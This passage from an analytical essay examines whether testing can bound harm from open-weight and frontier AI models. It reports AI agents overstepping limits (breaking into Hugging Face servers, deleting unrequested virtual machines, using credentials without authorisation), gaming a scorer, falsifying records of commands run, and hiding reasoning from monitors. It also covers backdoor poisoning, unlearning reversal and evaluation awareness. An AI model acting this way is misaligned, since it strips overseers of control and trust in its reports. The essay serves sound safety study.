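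A short trial is unlikely to reveal a risk of rare disasters. If a model in general use would contribute to one major attack a year on average, the chance of seeing such an attack in any given two weeks is about 4 percent, so a developer should expect two quiet weeks whether or not the model is dangerous. Even nine months, the length of the GPT-2 process, would give only about a 53 percent chance of seeing one. Both figures are too high for a hosted trial, because they assume that its users behave like the general public, while a developer chooses vetted partners because they are unlikely to attack anybody.

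A developer can try to get around this by counting attempts. For every successful attack there may be hundreds of failed or refused requests, and a company that hosts the model can see them. This should give useful warning about careless criminals. But an attacker who knows that the weights will be released in two weeks has good reason to wait, because he can then work unobserved and with the refusals removed. Announcing the date therefore makes monitoring less informative about the people the developer most needs to detect.

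OpenAI faced a similar limit with GPT-2. The company could read public forums, where it mostly found people with little technical understanding, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminal groups well. Tse and colleagues expect these same groups to account for most of the direct risk from the largest open-weight models.

### Time for repairs

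Supporters of staged release can reply that the time between stages is useful even if the developer learns nothing about the likely harm, because defenders can use it to fix weaknesses. Anthropic gave this reason for sharing Mythos Preview with selected organisations. Thinking Machines compares this to the computer security practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately, so that it can prepare a fix before the public learns of the flaw.

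Z.ai made the same case in its announcement, arguing that an open world needed an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and reported that its models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Defenders can also keep using open weights after release. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, because safeguards had made leading American models refuse to help.

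Two weeks is a short time for this work, though. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of its findings when it announced the model, and was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects. Such secrecy is normal and protects users, but someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and everyone who runs the software then has to install it. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 on August 28 could start looking for flaws that remained, including any that Z.ai's team had missed.

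Repair also works better for software than for biology, where Amodei warned that a defence could take years. By then other developers may have published equally capable models.

Within cybersecurity, the reply is a good one. Unlike the other arguments for staged release, it gives defenders a way to reduce the damage without first estimating how large it would be, because a corrected flaw can't be exploited by a criminal, a tampered copy of the model or a misaligned system acting on its own. A developer that relied on this argument would decide when to publish by checking how many of the serious flaws people had repaired, rather than setting a date in advance.

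## Whether testing can bound what a tampered model will do

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can modify the model. Some will train it to write better code, others will strip out its refusals, and a few may try to make it better at breaking into networks. Repairing software flaws before release limits the damage some of these versions can do, but the developer still has to assess the others. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to assess the distribution of possible versions, not just the one they trained.

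They sort the people who might make those versions into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tricks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. The best-resourced groups have money, data and computing comparable to those of the model's original developer.

Suppose M(B) is the highest score on some dangerous skill that anyone could get out of the weights with a budget B of computing, data and skilled labour. The developer would like to know M(B), but a test gives only the score that one team reached with one method, and M(B) is at least that high. Trying a second method can raise the estimate but never lower it, so more testing can bring the estimate closer to M(B) without showing how far off it is. M(B) also rises over time as people invent better training methods.

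### Testing with prompts and testing with tampering

Most safety tests leave a model's weights alone and vary the prompt, the text a user types in. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains why such tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. Models read text in word fragments called tokens, and there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all. Safety engineers design structures to carry several times their expected load. The researchers applied the same idea by testing models under attacks more severe than an ordinary user could attempt.

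Researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters and applied eight methods of *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove a particular kind of knowledge. This produced 65 altered models, including one that another team had published. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that used only prompts and six that changed the model's weights or its internal signals. They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

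The table shows the original model and three of the eight methods.

| Model | Score before attack | After the best prompting attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of long answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

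A tester who used only prompts would have thought that most of these methods worked. Across all eight, the best prompting attack recovered between 1 and 14 percentage points, while tampering recovered at least 31 points for every method except Tamper Attack Resistance. That method held up best, but it left a model that often struggled to write fluently, which few people would want to use. Fine-tuning undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of examples.)

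Tampering tests can also help a developer who keeps the weights private. In these experiments, fine-tuning usually recovered more than any prompting attack did, so the result can serve as a cautious estimate of what users might later achieve with prompts nobody has invented yet. This pattern isn't guaranteed, and the original Llama 3 was an exception. The claim by Tse and colleagues that tampering tests give tighter upper bounds is strongest in this setting. It doesn't apply to a model with published weights, because attackers can tamper with it too.

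Some findings suggest that testers won't need to try every attack. Three factors explained 89 percent of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, so a model's resistance to a few different attacks is a good guide to its resistance to others. But those eleven covered only part of what people can do with weights. Casper and colleagues mention merging two models, storing a model at lower numerical precision, and training a new model on an old one's answers, and they note that researchers have not yet made a determined effort to test tamper-resistant defences against these changes.

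In March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. They feared that the lack of a standard procedure would encourage developers to pass weak tests with superficial safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to supply a common procedure, and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

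### How long trained safeguards last

If safeguards survived tampering, a developer could worry less about finding the exact maximum. But trained refusals are easy to remove. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten examples were enough to break the refusals of GPT-3.5, a hosted model. Tse and colleagues report that some leading unlearning methods fail after fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. This suggests that unlearning often hides knowledge without deleting it, since ten unrelated examples could not have taught the model the subject again.

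Researchers have also tried to train models so that later fine-tuning fails. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of hostile examples. According to Casper's group, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other teams attack them, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* said in August 2025 that a few dozen examples could undo existing methods within minutes.

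The gap between the inventors' figures and the independent ones matters for release decisions because a developer who relies on the inventors' figures will underestimate M(B). An attacker can keep changing the training data, learning rate and method until something works, while an inventor may try only a few settings and stop when the defence holds.

### Filtering the training data

A more durable approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some models got unfiltered text. For others, the researchers filtered out documents that might bear on biological threats, using a list of keywords and, in some cases, a small classifier to check the documents the list caught. The stricter filter removed about 8 percent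 of documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, outperforming defences added after training by more than a factor of ten. This is the strongest result so far for any safeguard built into published weights. It supports the intuition that learning a subject takes more work than recovering knowledge that training had only suppressed.

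A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Combining the filter with circuit-breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defences the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents to read. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for answers in their own field better than novices do, so a filtered model with a search tool may still be less useful than an unfiltered one. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this in large models.

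Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. According to the evidence Casper's group collected, it works when developers remove an entire area of science, but does not work durably for general tendencies such as toxicity or for narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use nearly the same knowledge. The group also reports that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that the details of the method matter a great deal.

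The main doubt is about the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full attack takes about ten hours on one high-end chip, or roughly $50, and that even a careful attacker using current methods would spend under $100. Ten thousand steps use 300 million tokens, which is only about 0.05 percent of the amount of text the model was trained on.

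Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in words. Biologists use these models to predict what a mutation will do, and the developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, especially the larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Recovering the lost performance in the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79.

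That price is for an attacker who has suitable data and knows how to train a model. Some attackers have neither, and Casper's group say it is unclear how much the need for data would hinder attackers. That need is a weak obstacle where the filter removed public text, since much of that text is still available.

Newer methods increase the amount of training an attacker needs to restore dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo a leading unlearning method. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the text and also suppressed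 medical knowledge throughout the first stage of training. A model of 1 billion parameters trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

If that factor of 20 carried over to the *Deep Ignorance* models, which nobody has shown, an attack costing $100 would cost about $2,000. That might discourage a curious teenager, but not a criminal group. Larger models should cost more to restore. Maiwald's group did find that the cost rose with model size, though their largest model was still tiny by 2026 standards. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering harder. In an estimate of harm, a good filter therefore lowers M(B) for small budgets and leaves it nearly unchanged for large ones.

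### One base model, two months apart

Academic experiments use small budgets, so they are weak evidence of what a whole company could do with a set of weights. Two models from Z.ai give some indication. The company published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and on August 14 announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains, including a rise from 24.4 to 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, to post-training, the further training that follows the long first stage.

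Two governments had assessed GLM-5.2 in the meantime. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The UK AI Security Institute placed the model four to seven months behind the best closed models. Both assessments may have been accurate, but they described only one version of the weights, and about five weeks after the American report Z.ai had a much stronger version.

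Z.ai ran the hacking tests itself, so its numbers need checking. CAISI independently tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got 21.4 percent, three points below Z.ai's figure. The two used different software to run the test, and Z.ai combined a task's achievements across three rounds, which tends to raise a score. The three-point difference is small compared with the 30-point gain Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, so its figure for GLM-5.2 looks sound. The 54.4 percent it reported for GLM-5.3 has not been independently confirmed.

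Outsiders ran some of the other tests. On a professional-work test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the score rose from 1,508 to 1,769. KrASIA reports that FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, ranked GLM-5.3 second and GLM-5.2 fifth. These results make a large general improvement credible, but they don't confirm how much the model improved at hacking.

The gain probably did not come from removing refusals, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it with its safeguards in place. Its low score therefore seems to reflect what it could do at the time. CAISI did not test any copy with the refusals removed, and it described its findings on safeguards as a lower bound.

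OpenAI got a very different result with gpt-oss, where extra cybersecurity training barely helped. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose. But a developer who had run a modest tampering test on GLM-5.2 in June could easily have reported an upper limit on its attack skill that Z.ai exceeded in August. Z.ai did not set out to produce the jump in attack skill, so a team that did might have gone further.

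This example may not apply widely, because Z.ai has expert staff, its own training data and a great deal of computing power, and it may not have started from exactly the files that outsiders can download. Few criminals could repeat the work. The example is most relevant to states and large companies that can afford further training but would struggle to build an equally good base model. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any material change in post-training, but a developer can do this only for the versions it makes itself.

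### Behaviour planted with a few documents

Tampering tests check for skills that a tester can name. They do little to detect a backdoor, because a tester can't try every possible trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions measured how much bad data it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

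The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but it did not work reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of that text. On this evidence, a larger model gives little protection, although many people had assumed that larger models would be harder to poison because an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the data.

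How much harm this implies is open to dispute. Gibberish is a nuisance, and the experiment did not show that 250 documents could make a model do something worse, such as write insecure code for chosen victims. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. An attacker has to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training may weaken their effect.

These obstacles do little to stop someone who plants a backdoor after release, because that person can fine-tune the published model directly and share the result as an improved version. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the kinds of tampering that researchers had not yet studied adversarially alongside tamper-resistant defences, so even many clean test results on a shared copy are weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

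### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

A person can also corrupt a model without planning the result. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes gave misaligned answers, including dangerous advice and praise for AI domination of humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and about 6 percent of the time on a broader set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

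To test whether the flawed code itself was responsible, the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a computer security class. The model trained on these did not become broadly misaligned, so what it learned seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code. In another version of the experiment, the model gave misaligned answers only when a trigger was present, so ordinary questions would not have revealed them.

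Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). It appeared in models as small as 500 million parameters and reached rates of up to 40 percent. In January 2026, the original team reported in *Nature* rates as high as 50 percent in some newer models.

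These rates measure how often a model gives alarming answers to open-ended questions, not how much harm it would do. A model that openly praises tyranny is likely to lose its users' trust before it does much damage, and someone who wants to use a model for crime would probably prefer a reliable one. The problem can also be easy to fix once someone notices it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely restored a model.

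The more worrying case is a business that fine-tunes an open model on flawed data and then lets it act as an agent, with access to email, code or money. The fine-tuning might not make the model more capable, so a worst-case test of its skills could still be accurate. But the estimate of how often the model would use those skills harmfully would be wrong, and the business and the original developer might both be unaware of it.

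## Whether testing can foresee what a misaligned system will do

When a model picks up a bad habit in its original training, there may be no particular change to investigate, whereas a business that fine-tunes an open model on bad data at least knows that it changed something. The developer also has no attacker whose plans it could study, so it has to work out for itself what the model might do wrong.

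An analyst studying misuse can start from people and what they want. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models the company released in July 2026, lists the cyberattacks OpenAI most wants to prevent, such as a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems, and describes who might attempt them and what skills and money those people lack. Nobody can write a similar list for a misaligned model with much confidence, because its harmful aim is unknown. The model may not even have a lasting aim, only habits that do damage in some situations.

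For example, someone at OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it cleared out three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. If the machines had been where Sol looked, it would have seemed obedient.

### Whether a model can recognise a test

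A capable model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They look for it mainly in the reasoning a model writes before acting, which sometimes includes a comment that the situation looks artificial.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage when it gave the model ordinary research tasks. It then placed Sol in the middle of tasks where sabotage had already begun, and Sol continued the sabotage about 1 percent of the time. In 3.2 percent of the ordinary runs and 9 percent of the runs where sabotage had already begun, Sol wrote that it might be in a test.

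Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16 percent of Sol's runs, compared with 43 percent for a version of the earlier GPT-5.5. The lower rate may not be an improvement, because Sol may have recognised tests without writing it down, rather than recognising fewer of them. Recognising a test also doesn't show a model how to pass it. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 percent of runs.

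Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may be careless because it assumes its actions have no real consequences.

OpenAI's best answer to this problem is to build tests from real use. It takes past conversations, has the new model write its own last reply, and counts how often that reply is bad. In these tests, Sol almost never wrote about being graded. For tasks that use a computer, OpenAI also has to simulate how files and programs would respond. When it showed a model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, the model chose wrong 42 percent of the time. With perfect simulations it would be wrong 50 percent of the time, so these were fairly realistic. But the method can only show how a new model handles situations that people have already put an older model in.

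The problem grew with OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Transformer describes Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated and reports that it can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that these findings came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra hides one line of reasoning inside unrelated text, but it still concluded that researchers need ways to check a model's aims that don't depend only on reading its reasoning.

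### What a thousand clean runs show

Suppose a developer solves this problem completely, so that its tests look exactly like real use. It runs a model 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)^1000

A system that fails in about 0.3 percent of uses has a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without a failure. After 1,000 clean runs, the developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate might be zero, but the test can't show that. For n clean runs the limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs. This might be practical for short answers, but it is much harder for agents that work for days and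 produce records that somebody has to check.

Evaluation awareness weakens the limit further. If a model recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 of the 1,000 runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The limit is then 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The developer would not know this, because it can't tell which runs the model recognised as tests.

Developers' verbal ratings are even harder to turn into a limit. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in one system card and "low" in a later one. The change is a useful warning, but "low" might mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and that difference could decide whether to release a model. OpenAI similarly wrote that Sol's rates of misaligned behaviour "remain low", but a low rate per task can still mean many incidents. If a model did something seriously wrong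 in one task out of 100,000 and people gave it 100 million tasks a day, it would do so 1,000 times a day.

### When copies act together or conditions change

The 3/n rule assumes that test runs are independent. That assumption is reasonable when testers start each copy of a model separately and the copies can't communicate, but it fails if one copy can pass a discovery to the others.

Suppose one agent in 10,000 would look for a way to contact other agents. A developer that tested 1,000 agents separately would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none of them try. If it then launched 20,000 agents together, there would be about an 86 percent chance that at least one would try. If that agent succeeded, others might join it, including agents that would never have tried it themselves. The harm would depend on how readily agents join in, which the separate tests did not measure.

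The developer can learn how groups behave only by testing groups, which gives far less evidence from the same number of agents. A thousand agents in ten groups of 100 give only ten independent results. If no group fails, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of such groups would. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, notes that even the size of a group of AI agents can change how the group behaves. A clean result for groups of 100 might therefore not hold for groups of 1,000.

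The rule also assumes that test conditions match later ones, but a model's failure rate depends on the task. Suppose a model misbehaves on one in a million ordinary tasks but on one in ten impossible tasks. If one task in 1,000 is impossible, the overall rate is about one in 10,000. If one task in five is impossible, the rate rises to about one in 50, although the model has not changed.

### What OpenAI expected in July 2026

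OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026. Two days later, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the hosting site Hugging Face.

| Subject | OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.6 | What happened that month |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Unable to complete an attack on a well-protected target by itself | Agents, mostly running a different model, took over production servers at another company |
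| Misaligned acts | More common than with GPT-5.5, but rare | About 700 agents joined one attack |
| New kinds of misconduct | None found in simulated ChatGPT conversations | Agents with separate tasks pooled their work and adopted aims from one another |

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. The main model in the attack was an internal research model, similar in scale to Sol, that the company never meant to release and that the assessment did not cover. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5 percent. The assessment also warned that Sol could be too persistent, and described a case in which it had used login credentials without the user's authorisation. The blogger thezvi, who read an early version, was already worried in *GPT-5.6* about the model's willingness to override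 users' restrictions.

OpenAI had identified the tendency in a closely related model, but had not foreseen what would happen when many agents with that tendency faced problems they couldn't solve.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of about a fifth of the tasks, and some were impossible because the flaw could not support an attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some found a way to leave messages for others, and later to reach the internet.

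Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the episode for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent started the main message board by asking for help with an impossible task, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours.

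Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers to all their tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check whether they had reached each answer by the intended method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to steal solutions. (OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online.) OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. An analyst listing the aims of a dangerous AI system beforehand would probably not have included such a trivial one.

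Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Two other outside services were affected. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were not affected. These details come from OpenAI, and the METR and Redwood investigators were not asked to check how far the break-in went.

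A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent with the same access and a destructive aim could have done much more harm, so the actual losses are a poor guide to the maximum possible damage.

Agents also behaved differently when they were in contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. It might have passed a test if it had been tested alone. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part, which makes it even harder to predict how a group will behave by testing a sample of its members.

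### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence that something was wrong. An agent left its first note for others on May 12, during training. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand that agents were communicating.

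OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it without the company noticing.

OpenAI had also switched off protections that its customers' models normally have, which was sensible in a test of how well the models could hack. It later measured how often a model would attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the figure applies only where OpenAI controls the setting.

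OpenAI was not running its tools for monitoring written reasoning on these tests either. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate in August, after it used the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert also has to lead to action, and an alert in June had not done so.

The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work. The records were so numerous and long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In more than 7 percent of the records, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. The cases they saw were small and easy to spot, but investigators who rely on a model's records to learn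 what it did now have to consider whether the model altered them.

### Incidents at Anthropic and in British tests

Anthropic and Meta also had this problem. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models, one of them internal, breached three organisations. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, and the incidents went back to April. Meta reported a similar break-in by one of its models.

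In a small incident during AISI's own testing, Sol responded to an impossible task by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute. Sol attempted to cheat in 12 percent of AISI's hacking tests, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. A developer that looked only at this comparison might have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra gave even more contradictory results. OpenAI announced in September that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI then found Astra more likely than Sol to attack targets outside its task by tampering with software those targets relied on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra did this in 29.2 percent of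 runs and Sol in 6.3 percent. The attacks were all simulated, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were off.

Both findings could be correct. OpenAI measured a wide range of behavior, while AISI created a situation where an attack was possible and useful. Astra may behave better than Sol most of the time but worse in the rare cases that matter most. An average would not show this. To estimate harm, a developer needs to know the failure rate in the worst situations and how often those situations will arise.

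### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the plan in late September because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or report its actions accurately. Mint, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

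The problem seems to have come with the model's greater persistence. Users normally welcome a model that keeps working when a task becomes difficult, but persistence had also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

A good test result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its better-aligned model, and weeks later judged that model's successor unfit for release.

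In a separate incident on September 20, an agent using a different model got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This response was faster than in the spring and summer, when similar warnings had gone weeks without an adequate response, but two and a half hours is still a long time for software that can act in seconds. After the July attack, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. It is not clear whether the September alert counted as severe.

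### Whether assessment failed or worked

In 2026, OpenAI found a problem in GPT-6.1 Astra and kept the model from the public, which some people see as evidence that assessment works. Baronchelli compares this to a carmaker refusing to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and finds it peculiar that anyone debates the decision. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, also welcomed the decision, but wanted independent oversight of how the company makes such choices.

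This reading fits GPT-6.1 Astra well. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own tests, which is good evidence that it took them seriously but doesn't show that they could predict how much harm the model would have done. Baronchelli says the published information doesn't show how likely harm was, and now that OpenAI has withheld the model, nobody will find out from its use. A developer can sensibly reject a model without knowing how likely harm is, just as a carmaker can reject faulty brakes without predicting how many crashes they would cause.

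This reading doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well. The model was not public, yet it damaged another company during a test, so finding a problem before release doesn't always mean finding it before it causes harm. OpenAI says that the incident should never have occurred and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. That was partly a management failure, which better procedures can correct.

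OpenAI's failure to predict a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents is harder to correct. The company missed it even though its researchers had access to the model, its training records and its written reasoning, and agents had been leaving one another messages for two months. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the episode was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. If later models hide their intentions better, the absence of another such incident would be weak evidence that they are safe.

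These cases support holding back a model that does badly on a test, but they give much less support to treating a good result as a limit on the damage a model could cause. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Both are sensible responses to the July incident, and future models will probably do better on tests that resemble ExploitGym. Barez warns that training a model to pass the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause, and asks for evidence that the improvement holds in other situations. OpenAI would have to look for that evidence in situations unlike the ones it trained on, and it accepts that the next incident may not resemble this one.

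## How a capability turns into an amount of damage

Even if a developer knew exactly what its model and every altered copy could do, and every harmful tendency they had, it would still not know how much damage the model would cause. A test of hacking or biology produces only a score. To estimate deaths or financial losses from that score, the developer has to make assumptions about who would misuse the model, how often they would try, and what would happen when they succeeded.

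### The risk chain

Analysts usually multiply four quantities:

expected harm per year = number of actors × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss from a success

Take an invented example in which 1,000 people have access to a model and would like to start an epidemic. Each year 1 percent of them try, which makes ten attempts. Five percent of attempts succeed, and each success kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is

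1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5,000 deaths a year

About 60 percent of years would have no deaths and the rest would have at least 10,000 each, so no single year would resemble that average.

Suppose each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the combined error is 3⁴, or 81-fold, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 62 deaths to 405,000. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out. The combined error is then roughly 3^√4, or ninefold, which gives a range of about 560 to 45,000 deaths.

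Independence is a generous assumption. An analyst who overrates a model will probably overrate both how many people it tempts and how many of them it helps to succeed. The errors also don't balance out in the average, because 45,000 is much further above 5,000 than 560 is below it. If 5,000 is the middle estimate and there is a 90 percent chance that the truth lies within the ninefold range, the average over all the possibilities is about 12,000 deaths. (This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

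Developers' tests mostly help estimate the chance of success. Zhang finds that pre-release assessments routinely leave assumptions about attackers unstated or unsupported, so readers often can't tell how many attackers the developer assumed.

An attacker has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In a hypothetical attack with five stages, each with a 55 percent chance of success, the attacker completes all five about 5 percent of the time. A model that makes two of the stages certain raises this to about 17 percent. If instead four stages are already easy and the fifth succeeds only 5 percent of the time, the overall chance is still about 5 percent, but a model that helps only with the easy stages adds almost nothing.

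This is the main reason to think a model with excellent knowledge of biology might do little harm, since the hard stages may be physical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying too heavily on this argument. An attacker can often get through a stage in more than one way. If three independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 49 percent. Laboratory automation may also make the physical stages easier over time.

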